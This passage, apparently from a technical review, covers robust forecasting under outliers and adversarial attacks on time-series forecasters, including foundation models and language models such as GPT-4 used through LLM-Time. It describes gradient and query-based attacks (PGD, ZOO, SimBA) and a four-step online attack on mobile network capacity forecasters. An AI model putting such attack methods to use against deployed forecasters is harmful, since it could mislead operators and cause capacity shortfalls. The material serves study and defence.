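Muler and colleagues prove that on a long clean series from an ARMA model, the method chooses the ordinary residuals. The estimate then converges to the true parameters and has a known sampling distribution, which the filter-based estimates lack. The main practical difficulty is minimising functions that can have several local minima. A grid of starting values is enough for models with up to three coefficients. For longer autoregressions, Muma and Zoubir avoid this search by building the model up one order at a time.

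To test the estimates, Muler and colleagues simulated 500 series of 200 readings each and added outliers of size 4 or 6 to every tenth reading. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated AR(1) coefficient, whose true value was 0.5.

| Estimate | No outliers | Size 4 | Size 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.0036 | 0.103 | 0.189 |
| Two-step, ordinary residuals only | 0.0045 | 0.085 | 0.132 |
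| Two-step, both kinds of residual | 0.0042 | 0.014 | 0.0048 |
| Chen and Liu's detection, cutoff 3 | 0.0036 | 0.096 | 0.047 |
| Estimate based on a robust filter | 0.0054 | 0.011 | 0.0076 |

With outliers of size 6, the maximum likelihood estimate of the coefficient was typically off by about 0.43, nearly the coefficient's whole value, while the full two-step estimate was off by about 0.07. The robust loss alone removed less than a third of the squared error. With a stricter cutoff, Chen and Liu's detection did no better than maximum likelihood, a clear case of masking. The two-step estimate was worse with outliers of size 4 than of size 6, because moderate outliers are harder to distinguish from ordinary shocks.

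These figures measure errors in a coefficient, not in a forecast. To protect the forecast as well, the forecaster has to apply the fitted model to the cleaned readings. The latest reading can then move an AR(1) forecast by at most a fixed multiple of $\phi\sigma$.

### Robust exponential smoothing

Gelper and colleagues build the cleaning into the forecasting recursion itself. The level moves towards a cleaned reading $y^*_t$ instead of the raw one:

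$$\ell_t = \alpha y^*_t + (1-\alpha)\ell_{t-1}, \qquad y^*_t = \hat y_{t|t-1} + \hat\sigma_t\,\psi\!\left(\frac{y_t-\hat y_{t|t-1}}{\hat\sigma_t}\right),$$

where $\hat y_{t|t-1}$ is the forecast made the day before and $\hat\sigma_t$ is the current estimate of the usual forecast error. The Huber function $\psi$ cuts off large values at $k$:

$$\psi(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } |x|<k,\\ k\,\operatorname{sign}(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad k=2.$$

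The cleaning rule leaves a reading unchanged if it is within two scale units of the forecast and moves any other reading to the nearest edge of that band. An attacker can therefore avoid the rule by staying inside the band. The Holt–Winters version uses the same cleaned value in its equations for trend and season.

The rule depends on $\hat\sigma_t$, which outliers can also corrupt. An earlier robust method by Tomáš Cipra updated the scale with a fraction of the latest absolute error. Croux, Gelper and Fried (2008), in *Computational aspects of robust Holt-Winters smoothing based on M-estimation*, object that a single extreme error can make this scale arbitrarily large. The band then becomes so wide that later outliers pass through it. Gelper and colleagues use a bounded update instead:

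$$\hat\sigma_t^2 = \lambda_\sigma\,\rho\!\left(\frac{r_t}{\hat\sigma_{t-1}}\right)\hat\sigma_{t-1}^2 + (1-\lambda_\sigma)\,\hat\sigma_{t-1}^2, \qquad \rho(x) = \begin{cases} 2.52\left(1-(1-x^2/4)^3\right) & \text{if } |x|\le 2,\\ 2.52 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\lambda_\sigma=0.2$, one reading can multiply the variance by at most 0.2 × 2.52 + 0.8 = 1.304, so it can raise the scale by at most 14%.

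In the workshop's series, the reading of 161 on day 8 raised the forecast for day 11 from 100.04 to 107.54. The forecast for day 8 was 101.3. If the scale was 2 before that day, it rises to 2.28, and the rule replaces 161 with 105.9. The forecast for day 11 is then 100.65, and it would be the same if the clerk had written 1,610.

The choice of smoothing parameters also needs protection, because outliers push the usual choice towards zero. Instead of the mean squared forecast error, Gelper and colleagues minimise

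$$\tau^2 = \frac{s_T^2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho\!\left(\frac{r_t}{s_T}\right), \qquad s_T = 1.48\,\operatorname{med}_t|r_t| ,$$

in which no single forecast error can count for more than a fixed amount. They also start the recursion from medians instead of means.

### What the simulations found

Gelper and colleagues simulated 1,000 series with a slowly changing level and trend. They ran each method on 100 readings and measured its error in forecasting the next one. In two of the settings, an average of 5% of the readings had outlying errors. Symmetric outliers came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 20, compared with the usual 1. Asymmetric outliers had a mean of 20. The table gives mean squared forecast errors.

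| Method | Clean data | Symmetric outliers | Asymmetric outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Holt–Winters | 1.76 | 7.00 | 32.26 |
| Two-standard-deviation rule, then standard | 1.84 | 2.43 | 10.34 |
| Cipra's robust method | 1.79 | 3.92 | 29.85 |
| Robust Holt–Winters, unbounded scale | 1.83 | 2.65 | 16.96 |
| Robust Holt–Winters | 1.86 | 2.10 | 2.21 |

On clean data, the full robust method's error was about 6% higher than the standard method's. With asymmetric outliers, it was about one-fifteenth of the standard method's. Much of that reduction came from the bounded scale, since the same cleaning rule with an unbounded scale had an error of 16.96. The robust method's smoothing parameters were also more stable. Asymmetric outliers reduced the average smoothing parameter for the level from 0.36 to 0.14 in the standard method, but only from 0.39 to 0.37 in the robust method.

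Two features of the design favour the robust method. Gelper and colleagues put no outliers in the forecast period, reasoning that nobody can predict them. They also placed outliers at random times, so only about one series in twenty had one in its last reading, where an outlier does the most damage.

Gelper and colleagues' real example, a monthly series of telephone extensions in part of Canada from 1966 to 1973, does have outliers at the end. A price promotion caused an enormous peak in month 83 that spilled over into month 84. They forecast months 85 to 89 from the first 84 readings. The mean squared error was 2,423 for standard Holt–Winters, 174 with the two-standard-deviation rule and 37 for the robust method. But the robust method did well because the promotion was temporary. If new customers had kept coming at the same rate, discounting the last two readings would have been a mistake.

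### An outlier at the end of the window

Ledolter (1989), in *The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models*, divides an outlier's effect on a forecast into a carry-over effect, through the readings that enter the forecast, and a bias in the coefficients. Both effects are small, and the forecast barely changes, unless the outlier is close to the forecast origin, the last reading before the forecast. An outlier anywhere in the series, however, widens the prediction intervals, the ranges that forecasters put around a forecast, because it inflates the estimated variance of the shocks.

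At the forecast origin itself, the carry-over effect is largest and the data contain the least information about what happened. Chen and Liu consider four explanations for a strange reading: an additive outlier, an innovation outlier, a level shift, and a temporary change that fades gradually. Each predicts a different pattern in the residuals from that day on, and they estimate the size of the event by regressing the residuals on the pattern. All four patterns begin with the same value, 1. If the strange reading is the last one, only that first value is available, and all four estimates equal the last residual:

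$$\hat\omega_{\text{additive}} = \hat\omega_{\text{innovation}} = \hat\omega_{\text{shift}} = \hat\omega_{\text{temporary}} = r_n .$$

No test on the series alone can then tell the explanations apart, although they can imply very different forecasts. Suppose the workshop's meter shows 130 on day 10 instead of 100. The forecast for day 11 should be about 100 if the reading is a mistake and about 130 if the workshop has installed a new machine. Standard smoothing with $\alpha=0.5$ gives 115, about 15 off in either case. The robust method, again starting with a scale of 2, gives 102.4, which is nearly right for a mistake but about 28 too low for a new machine.

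The robust method also adapts slowly if the shift is real. If the readings stay at 130, standard smoothing comes within 5 units of the new level after three readings, while the robust method needs eight. It keeps treating the new readings as outliers until its level and scale have grown enough. Gelper and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses some accuracy after a level shift for this reason. *Level Shifts, Temporary Changes and forecasting* (1995) found that untreated level shifts also make ARIMA forecasts considerably less accurate.

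Ruckdeschel, Spangl and Pupashenko (2012), in *Robust Kalman tracking and smoothing with propagating and non-propagating outliers*, describe ignoring errors and following real changes as conflicting goals. They work with the Kalman filter, a general recursive method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings, of which exponential smoothing is a special case. They propose a separate robust version for each goal. In the terms of exponential smoothing, with a forecast error $r$ and a function $H_b$ that cuts values off at $\pm b$, the two versions move the level by

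$$H_b(\alpha r) \quad\text{(ignore errors)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad r - H_b\big((1-\alpha)r\big) \quad\text{(follow changes)}.$$

With $r=30$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $b=2$, the level rises by 2 in the first version and by 28 in the second. The filter cannot immediately distinguish one kind of event from the other, so the user has to know in advance which to expect.

Chen and Liu (1993), in *Forecasting time series with outliers*, recommend a lower threshold for detecting outliers near the forecast origin, where a missed outlier does the most harm. They also conclude that statistical procedures may lack the information to identify the type of outlier there, and see this as a reason to combine forecasts with human judgment. For example, someone who knows about a promotion or a new machine can identify the type from that knowledge.

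### Automatic robust smoothing

In *Forecasting using Robust Exponential Smoothing with Damped Trend and Seasonal Components*, Crevits and Croux extend the method of Gelper and colleagues to fifteen variants of exponential smoothing. Their software uses a robust criterion to select a variant automatically, which helps companies because they often forecast thousands of series at once and cannot inspect each one. They also raise the cutoff $k$ from 2 to 3. With normally distributed errors, this reduces the share of good readings that the rule alters from about 4.6% to 0.3%.

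Using a robust method to select the model variant helps when the data contain outliers. In simulated series of 40 readings from the simplest variant, with 5% outliers, the standard method's typical forecast error rose from 0.085 when the right variant was given to 0.126 when it had to be selected. The robust method's error rose only from 0.052 to 0.054.

The results on real data are less favourable. Crevits and Croux compared the methods on the 3,003 business and economic series of the M3 forecasting competition. The average percentage error was 8.5% for the standard method and 9.5% for the robust one at one step ahead, and 17.0% and 21.5% at fifteen steps ahead. The medians at fifteen steps were much closer, at 9.0% and 9.3%, so a minority of series must account for most of the increase in average error. One plausible cause is that the robust method treats real changes in those series as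 outliers. Crevits and Croux advise using it only for series that contain outliers.

Barrow, Kourentzes and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic robust estimation for exponential smoothing*, estimate the smoothing parameters with robust techniques, including M-estimates and versions of boosting, which combines models fitted one after another. Several of these techniques beat maximum likelihood on several real datasets. This suggests that robust parameter estimation can improve forecasts of ordinary business data even where cleaning the latest readings does not, though the study of cleaning used different data.

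A low smoothing parameter makes exponential smoothing less sensitive to outliers but also makes it lag behind the true signal. *Solving Convex Quadratic Optimization with Indicators Over Structured Graphs* (2026) describes this tradeoff and proposes instead to identify outliers and smooth the series in a single optimisation problem.

### Training neural forecasters on contaminated data

The same problem arises when training neural forecasters, where an anomalous reading can be an input in some training examples and the target in another. *RobustTSF* (Cheng, Wen and colleagues, 2024) analyses the two cases separately.

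For targets, the choice of loss function is decisive. Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the targets have an anomalous value $y^A$ instead of the true value $y$, and that the loss $\ell$ satisfies $\ell(f,y)+\ell(f,y^A)=C$ for every forecast $f$. The expected loss on the contaminated data is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(f,y)+\varepsilon\,\ell(f,y^A) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(f,y)+\varepsilon C .$$

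If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the forecast that minimises this also minimises the loss on clean data. Absolute error satisfies the condition for any forecast between $y$ and $y^A$, because the forecast's distances from the two values add up to the gap between them. Squared error does not satisfy it. If the true value is 100 and one target in ten is recorded as 160, training with squared error leads to a forecast of 106, the mean of the targets, while absolute error leads to 100, the median. When the anomalies are symmetric around the true value, both losses lead to the right forecast.

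An anomaly's position in the input affects the forecast, as it does in ARIMA models. Cheng and colleagues trained a recurrent network on electricity data with clean targets and put anomalies in different parts of the input windows. The average absolute error was 0.182 on clean data. With anomalies that each added a constant to a reading, at a rate of 20%, the error was 0.182 when they were at the front of the window, 0.183 in the middle and 0.219 at the end.

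Their method, RobustTSF, combines the two findings. It fits a smooth trend to the series, discards training windows whose readings near the end are far from the trend, and trains on the rest using absolute error as the loss. The table gives average absolute errors on clean test data at the end of training, with 30% of the training readings replaced by a constant. Cheng and colleagues also report each method's best result during training, but identifying it requires looking at the test data.

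| Training method | Electricity, clean | Electricity, 30% replaced | Traffic, clean | Traffic, 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.205 | 0.354 | 0.199 | 0.451 |
| Absolute error | 0.198 | 0.245 | 0.202 | 0.307 |
| RobustTSF | 0.177 | 0.204 | 0.185 | 0.250 |

Changing the loss function accounts for most of the improvement on contaminated data, and discarding windows adds a smaller gain.

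Later methods differ mainly in what they do with suspicious data. *Selective Learning for Deep Time Series Forecasting* (2025) keeps every window but leaves uncertain and anomalous time steps out of the loss. *DropoutTS* (2026) criticises both approaches for discarding information. It keeps all the data but lets noisier examples use less of the network's capacity.

Robust training protects a network's parameters from anomalies in the training data, but the trained network's input can still contain anomalies. Ekstrand, Taghiyarrenani and Nowaczyk (2025), in *Contrastive Time-Series Forecasting with Anomalies*, note that RobustTSF assumes clean test data. They address the opposite case, in which the training data are clean and anomalies appear at test time. They add artificial anomalies to the training examples, some that affect only the input and leave the correct forecast unchanged, and others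 that continue into the future and change it. An extra penalty encourages the network's internal representation to change only as much as the correct forecast does. They report better accuracy under anomalous conditions on traffic, electricity and cash-demand data, with no loss on normal data.

The network can learn this distinction only if the window contains evidence of it. In their training examples, the input-only anomalies start in the first half of the window, so at least half a window of readings follows the start of each anomaly. When the last reading is the only strange one, a network given just the series has no more evidence than Chen and Liu's method, whose four estimates are equal in that case.

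## What is an adversarial perturbation of a forecast, and how much damage has been measured?

An adversarial perturbation is the solution to an optimisation problem. Among all the changes to the input window that the budget allows, the attacker looks for the one that moves the forecast furthest or brings it closest to a chosen target. Write $x$ for the true window of $L$ readings, $\delta$ for the change and $f$ for the forecaster. In the tests of six foundation models by Zhang and colleagues, the allowed changes are

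$$\mathcal S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_0 \le rL,\ \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\},$$

so the attacker may change at most a fraction $r$ of the readings, each by at most $\epsilon$. An untargeted attack maximises a distance $D$, such as the average absolute difference, between the attacked forecast and a reference. A targeted attack minimises the distance to a forecast that the attacker wants:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} D\big(f(x+\delta),\,y^{\text{ref}}\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_{\delta\in\mathcal S} D\big(f(x+\delta),\,y^{\text{target}}\big).$$

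Zhang and colleagues build their targets from the model's own forecast on clean data. They multiply that forecast by −1, halve it, double it, add a gradual drift, or shift only one part of the forecast period.

### The attacker does not know the future

An attacker cannot know the future values of the series, so Zhang and colleagues use the model's clean forecast, $f(x)$, as the reference. The attacker can compute this forecast, and it is close to the true values if the model is good.

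How well this substitute works depends on the forecaster's accuracy. If the clean forecast misses the truth by $e$ and the attack moves the forecast by $m$, the new error lies between $m-e$ and $m+e$, so the attack is certain to increase the error only if $m$ is more than $2e$. A smaller move may happen to bring the forecast closer to the truth, as it did when the workshop used 103 kilowatt-hours on day 11.

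Some researchers, such as Su and colleagues, instead give the attacker the true future values, which a real attacker could not know. Third, the attacker can make a separate forecast of the series and push the victim's forecast away from it.

### How attackers search for a perturbation

An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute the gradient of $D$, which gives the rate at which $D$ changes as each reading rises. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues devised for images, changes every reading by the full budget in the direction that increases $D$:

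$$\delta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(f(x),\,y^{\text{ref}})\big).$$

If the forecaster is linear and the attacker wants a higher forecast, one such step is the best possible attack within this budget. In the autoregression of Alfeld and colleagues, the gradient of the forecast is the pair of weights, 0.5 for Tuesday's value and −0.6 for Monday's, so the method raises Tuesday's value and lowers Monday's.

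In a neural network, the gradient changes as the window changes, and one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient after each one, and brings the perturbation back inside the budget whenever it leaves:

$$\delta^{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal S}\Big(\delta^k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta D(f(x+\delta^k),\,y^{\text{ref}})\big)\Big),$$

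where $\Pi_{\mathcal S}$ is the step that restores the budget. A targeted attack subtracts the gradient term instead of adding it. PGD starts from a small random perturbation. With the clean forecast as the reference, some such start is unavoidable, because the distance is zero before the attack begins and its gradient gives no direction to follow.

An attacker who can only send windows and observe forecasts has to find a direction by trial. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) estimates the gradient by nudging one reading up and then down by a small amount $h$ and comparing the results:

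$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{D(x+h e_i)-D(x-h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ is a change of 1 in reading $i$ alone. This takes two queries per reading. Zhang and colleagues allow it 500 queries, which is not quite enough to estimate the slope for each of 128 readings twice. It was the weakest attack in their tests.

The simple black-box attack (SimBA) picks a pattern at random, adds a little of it to the window and keeps the change if the attack improves. If not, it tries subtracting the pattern. It does not estimate gradients. A pattern can be a single reading, a smooth wave, or a wavelet, which changes a short run of neighbouring readings. Zhang and colleagues found that wavelets worked best. *TSFAdv*, a 2026 paper, exploits forecasters' particular sensitivity to certain frequencies, and its attack needs far fewer queries than earlier ones. An attacker with no access to the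 model can train a substitute on similar data, attack that, and hope that the perturbation also works on the real forecaster.

None of these searches is certain to find the worst perturbation of a neural forecaster, so the measured damage is a lower bound on the damage possible within the budget. A low figure can mean that the forecaster is robust or that the search was poor.

### From images to forecasts

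Researchers adapted the first attacks on neural forecasters almost directly from image recognition. According to Su and colleagues, they replaced the image with a window of readings and the classification loss with squared forecast error. Mode and Hoque used the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version in this way against convolutional and recurrent networks, and Heinrich and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) against wind power forecasts.

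Dang-Nhu, Singh, Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial attacks on probabilistic autoregressive forecasting models*, studied attacks on forecasters that output a distribution. Such a model simulates many possible futures one step at a time, feeding each simulated value back in as an input. To make the forecast too high or too low, the attacker has to work out how a change to the window shifts a summary of the simulations, such as their average.

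In *Robust multivariate time-series forecasting* (2023), Linbo Liu and colleagues attacked models that forecast many related series together. They changed the forecast for one series by altering the past values of a few others. For example, if a forecaster uses sales at neighbouring shops to predict sales at one shop, a rival could alter only the neighbours' records, and checking the target shop's own record would not reveal the attack.

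### Six foundation models

Zhang and colleagues attacked six foundation models on eight datasets, including road traffic, electricity, weather, solar power, sales and births. They ran PGD for 300 steps and SimBA with wavelets. The table shows results from the first version of their study. Each figure is the increase in average absolute error divided by the error without an attack, so 0.5 means the error is 50% higher and 33 means it is 34 times as large. The averages over the eight datasets are simple means of the published figures.

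| Model | PGD, average | PGD, range | SimBA, average | SimBA, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 33.1 | 14.6 to 48.8 | 2.24 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.31 | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.47 | 0.06 to 1.46 | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.92 | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.40 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | – | – | 0.43 | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | – | 1.35 | 0.52 to 2.50 |

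TimesFM, a Google model tested here in its 200-million-parameter version, was by far the most fragile. It was also among the most accurate on clean data, so accuracy on clean data doesn't show that a model is robust. On the sales data, its clean error was about 0.8 times average sales. An increase of 45 times would take the error to roughly 37 times average sales, and no retailer would order stock based on such a forecast. The result shows that the network is unstable, but an attacker who wanted someone to act on the forecast would need to cause a much smaller, more plausible error.

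Of the four models that Zhang and colleagues attacked with PGD, TimeMoE appears the most robust, but SimBA did more damage to it on all eight datasets while using much less information. An attacker who has the model's parameters can ignore them and run a query-only attack, so the best attack with the parameters must be at least as harmful as the best attack without them. PGD therefore failed to find the most damaging perturbations, and TimeMoE is at least as vulnerable as it was to SimBA.

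Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model's design. TimeMoE is a mixture of experts, in which a gate sends each input to a few of several sub-networks, and the gate may disrupt the gradient that PGD follows. The targeted attacks are consistent with this explanation. When the aim was to halve TimeMoE's forecast, PGD increased the forecast's distance from the target by 13%, while SimBA reduced it by 60%.

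Chronos and TabPFN-TS have no PGD results because they sort values into bins, which makes ordinary gradient attacks impractical. Their scores therefore measure robustness only to a weaker, search-based attack. UniTS did fairly well against both attacks, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its training on several tasks at once.

Steering a whole forecast was easier than steering part of it. PGD removed 58% of the distance between TimesFM's clean forecast and the same forecast multiplied by −1, and nearly 80% when the target was a drift. When the target shifted only the last quarter of the forecast period, PGD removed 29% of the distance for TimesFM and 1% for Moirai, and it moved UniTS's forecast much further from the target. Beyond a certain point, larger budgets stopped helping the targeted attacks and sometimes made them less accurate. This is again a limit of the search, because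 an attacker with a larger budget can still make a smaller change.

As in exponential smoothing and ARIMA, a reading's position mattered, and the readings with the steepest gradients were mostly those closest to the start of the forecast. A longer window improved accuracy on clean data but gave the attacker more readings to change. When the attacker could change half the readings, extending the window from 128 to 512 readings increased the error under PGD more than sevenfold. PGD also tended to do more damage to larger models, but SimBA did not.

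In a later version of the study, Zhang and colleagues report that perturbations designed for one model transfer poorly to another, so an attacker without access to the real forecaster would gain little by designing them on a different kind of model. They also report that fine-tuning the models on adversarially perturbed data makes them considerably more robust.

### Are these budgets small?

The largest perturbations that Zhang and colleagues allow are not small by every standard, although they describe the damage as coming from small perturbations. They scale the size limit by the variance of the window and use values of $\epsilon$ from 0.25 to 1. Five of the six models standardise the window to a variance of 1 before processing it. On that scale, an $\epsilon$ of 1 lets the attacker move a reading by a full standard deviation. If the attacker does this to every reading, the average squared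 change equals the variance of the series, so the perturbation is as large as the variation that the forecaster is trying to predict.

The figures in the table average over sixteen budgets, from a quarter of the readings changed by up to 0.25 to all of them changed by up to 1. Damage grows with the budget, so the average overstates the damage from the smallest attacks. The TimesFM result is still hard to dismiss on these grounds, because an input error of one standard deviation does not normally cause an output error dozens of times the usual size.

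Other researchers scale the budget differently, and the choice of scale can matter more than the nominal figure. Su and colleagues allow each reading to change by up to 10% of its own value. The workshop's readings are near 100 kilowatt-hours with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so this budget allows changes of about 10 kilowatt-hours, or seven standard deviations, which would be obvious on a chart. A budget of one standard deviation allows changes of only 1.4 kilowatt-hours. For a solar panel, the comparison can be reversed. At night, when output is zero, a 10% budget allows no change, while a budget of one standard deviation allows the data to show power being generated in the dark.

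Alfeld and colleagues base their limits on the attacker's resources, and Anand and Pappas base theirs on an alarm. These limits are less arbitrary than fixed caps, but setting them requires knowledge of a particular system. That may be why benchmark studies, which cover many datasets at once, prefer fixed caps.

### Language models and the random-noise control

A fixed cap on perturbation size is easier to interpret when the experiment also tests random noise of the same size. If the noise does as much damage as the attack, the cap is large, but if the noise does much less, the damage comes from the choice of perturbation. The first version of the foundation-model study does not include this control.

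*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on TimeGPT, a large pretrained forecaster, and LLM-Time, a method that writes the readings out as text and has a general language model continue the string of digits. The language models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMa and Mistral. The attacks use queries instead of gradients because some of these models are available only as online services, and because the forecast no longer varies smoothly with the readings once they are turned into text.

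Liu and colleagues found that their perturbations did much more damage than random noise of equal intensity across the different language models. A forecasting model can therefore tolerate ordinary measurement error of a given size and still fail under an error of the same size chosen by an attacker, even one who cannot inspect the model's parameters. The difference arises mathematically from how the errors in different readings add up.

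### One false value for each moment

The attacks described so far perturb each window separately, but overlapping windows share readings, and a real record holds only one value for each moment.

How much this restricts the attacker depends on the aim. Suppose the attacker can change each day's value by up to 0.1 in the earlier autoregression with weights of 0.5 and −0.6. With separate windows, the attacker could raise every forecast by 0.11. In a single record, Tuesday's value is the latest reading for Wednesday's forecast and the older one for Thursday's, so raising it pushes the first forecast up and the second down. The best way to raise all the forecasts is then to lower every value by 0.1, which raises each forecast by only 0.01. An attacker who just wants wrong forecasts can still move every forecast by 0.11, up one day and down the next, by raising and lowering the values on alternate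 days. In simple exponential smoothing, all the weights are positive, so the constraint does not reduce the damage an attacker can do.

Su and colleagues build the constraint into the search. For each reading, they add up the gradients of the forecast error from all the windows that contain it:

$$g_t = \sum_{i\,:\,t\,\in\,\text{window } i} \frac{\partial D_i}{\partial y_t},$$

where $D_i$ is the error of the forecast from window $i$. They then move the reading a small step in the direction of the combined gradient, with some momentum from earlier steps, and repeat this ten times. Their windows hold 96 readings, so a single reading can affect 96 forecasts, each covering the next 96 steps.

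They tested this on four neural forecasters with a budget of 10% of each reading. On data from electricity transformers, the average squared error rose by 10.9%, from 0.408 to 0.452. For comparison, they also ran four standard gradient attacks, choosing at random among the conflicting values for each moment to make them consistent. Those attacks raised the error by only 4.6% to 6.4%. Perturbations that are effective for separate windows therefore do less damage when combined at random, and planning for the overlap recovers part of the lost effect. On road-traffic data, several of the earlier attacks did not harm one of the forecasters, and some improved its accuracy.

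The 10.9% increase is far smaller than the TimesFM figures and also smaller than those for the other foundation models. Absolute error rose by 6.7%, while PGD raised it by 20% to 163% for TimeMoE, UniTS and Moirai on similar transformer data. The forecasters and budgets also differ, so these figures do not show how much of the gap the constraint explains. Su and colleagues still give the attacker one unrealistic advantage, because the search uses the whole test series, including values that a real attacker could not know when choosing the perturbation.

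### Attacks in real time

Attackers may also have to choose which time steps to attack. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, attack a convolutional network that forecasts household electricity use one step ahead. Their attacker sees the data as it arrives and acts in fewer than 10% of time steps. They report an increase in error of up to 2.42 times relative to an attack that does not select its time steps, not relative to clean forecasts.

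That comparison probably exaggerates the value of timing. The attack starts when the forecaster's prediction interval is unusually wide. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe these as moments of high confidence, but a wide interval normally indicates high uncertainty. Many of these moments also fall at peaks in demand. Forecasts are likely to be worse at such times even without an attack. The paper reports error only for the attacked steps and doesn't give the error for those same steps without the attack.

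The small effect of a larger budget is a reason to doubt that the attack caused most of the error at the selected moments. In the homes of the Pecan Street dataset, tripling the budget of the simplest gradient attack raised the error of the selective version from 0.230 to 0.257 and that of the non-selective version from 0.098 to 0.161. If the attack had caused most of the error at the selected moments, tripling its budget should have added more than 0.027.

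Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil, in *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, set stricter conditions and report clean errors. Their forecaster tells a mobile network how much capacity to reserve at a cell for the next ten minutes, based on the last six traffic readings. The attacker can change only the current reading, because earlier ones are already on record, and does not know future traffic. The attack has four steps:

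1. The attacker makes a separate forecast of the next traffic value.
2. The attacker queries the network's forecaster three times, with the current reading unchanged, raised by $\epsilon$ and lowered by $\epsilon$.
3. The attacker works out how costly each of the three forecasts would be if the traffic forecast from step 1 were right.
4. The attacker makes the most costly change, or none if both changes would reduce the cost.

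The attacker raises the reading by generating traffic with devices on the network, and lowers it by disconnecting devices that are normally busy. The limit $\epsilon$ is a share of peak traffic, so an attacker with a limit of 10% can double a reading taken at a quiet hour.

The cost reflects the fact that too little capacity is much worse for an operator than too much. If $z$ is the reserved capacity minus the actual traffic, as a share of the peak, the cost in these experiments is

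$$\text{cost}(z) = \begin{cases} 1-0.1z & \text{if } z\le 0,\\ 1-10z & \text{if } 0<z\le 0.1,\\ z-0.1 & \text{if } z>0.1.\end{cases}$$

The best forecast is 0.1 above the actual traffic and has zero loss. Raising it by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the loss, but lowering it by 0.1 adds 1. The table gives average results for an attacker with a fairly accurate traffic forecast and a budget of 10% of peak traffic.

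| | Milan, clean | Milan, attacked | ITU data, clean | ITU data, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Forecasts with too little capacity | 2.9% | 10.5% | 2.3% | 4.4% |

The attack shifted the forecasts by similar amounts on both datasets, about 21% for Milan and 17% for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) data. It did more harm in Milan because more of the clean forecasts there were only just above the actual traffic, where a small downward shift causes a shortage. Error measures such as squared error do not capture how shifts of the same size can have very different consequences.

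The attack was weaker when the attacker did not know the future, but it still worked. In Milan, it raised the cost to about 2.4 times its clean value when the attacker used its own traffic forecast, and to 3.1 times when Miermont and colleagues supplied the true future value. An experiment that assumed knowledge of the future would have overstated the increase in cost by about half. The 2.4 figure may also be somewhat high, because the simulated forecast was the true value plus random error, and a real forecast could also be biased.

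Miermont and colleagues also ran a control that changed each reading by the same amount but chose the direction at random. The planned attack consistently did more harm on both datasets. But when they retrained the forecasters on the corrupted data and tested them on clean data, the random changes did more harm. With a budget of 10% of the peak, random changes added 0.10 to the cost and planned ones added 0.06. With a budget of 20%, the figures were 0.25 and 0.02. They suggest that the planned changes follow a pattern that the network can learn without losing accuracy on clean data.

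## Why does a chosen perturbation do more harm than random noise of the same size?

Random errors in different readings push a forecast in different directions and partly cancel, whereas an attacker chooses the direction of each error so that they all push the forecast the same way. Once their parameters are fixed, exponential smoothing and ARIMA forecast with a weighted sum of past readings, so simple algebra gives the exact difference between the effects of random and chosen errors.

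### How errors add up in a weighted sum

Suppose the forecast is a constant plus $\sum_i w_i y_i$, where $w_i$ is the weight on reading $i$. Changing each reading by $\delta_i$ shifts the forecast by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. If no reading may change by more than $e$, each term is at most $e|w_i|$. The attacker reaches that limit by raising every reading with a positive weight and lowering every reading with a negative one:

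$$\text{worst shift} = e\sum_{i=1}^{L}|w_i| .$$

Now suppose that the errors are independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation $e$. The variances of the terms add up, so the shift in the forecast has

$$\text{standard deviation} = e\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{L}w_i^2} .$$

A fair comparison uses noise that shifts each reading up or down by exactly $e$, with a separate coin toss deciding each direction. This noise has a standard deviation of $e$ and never exceeds the attacker's budget. With 128 readings, the chance that it produces the most harmful pattern is about 1 in $3\times10^{38}$.

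Dividing the first result by the second gives the attacker's advantage over noise, which always lies between two limits:

$$1 \;\le\; \frac{\sum_i|w_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}} \;\le\; \sqrt{L} .$$

The advantage is 1 if a single reading has all the weight, because there is nothing to cancel. It reaches its maximum of $\sqrt L$, or about 11.3 for 128 readings, if all the weights have the same absolute size. Weights drawn at random from a normal distribution give an advantage of about $0.8\sqrt L$, or 9 for 128 readings. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) proves a similar square-root law for linear classifiers with random weights.

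When the limit is on the average squared change, the advantage of a chosen perturbation over noise no longer depends on the weights. If that average may not exceed $e^2$, the most harmful perturbation is proportional to the weights and shifts the forecast by $e\sqrt{L}\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. This is $\sqrt L$ times the standard deviation of the shift caused by random noise of standard deviation $e$. In the workshop's ten-day series, with $\alpha=0.5$, noise of standard deviation 2 causes a shift with a standard deviation of about 1.15. Multiplying by $\sqrt{10}$ gives 3.65, the worst shift found earlier for an average squared change of 4.

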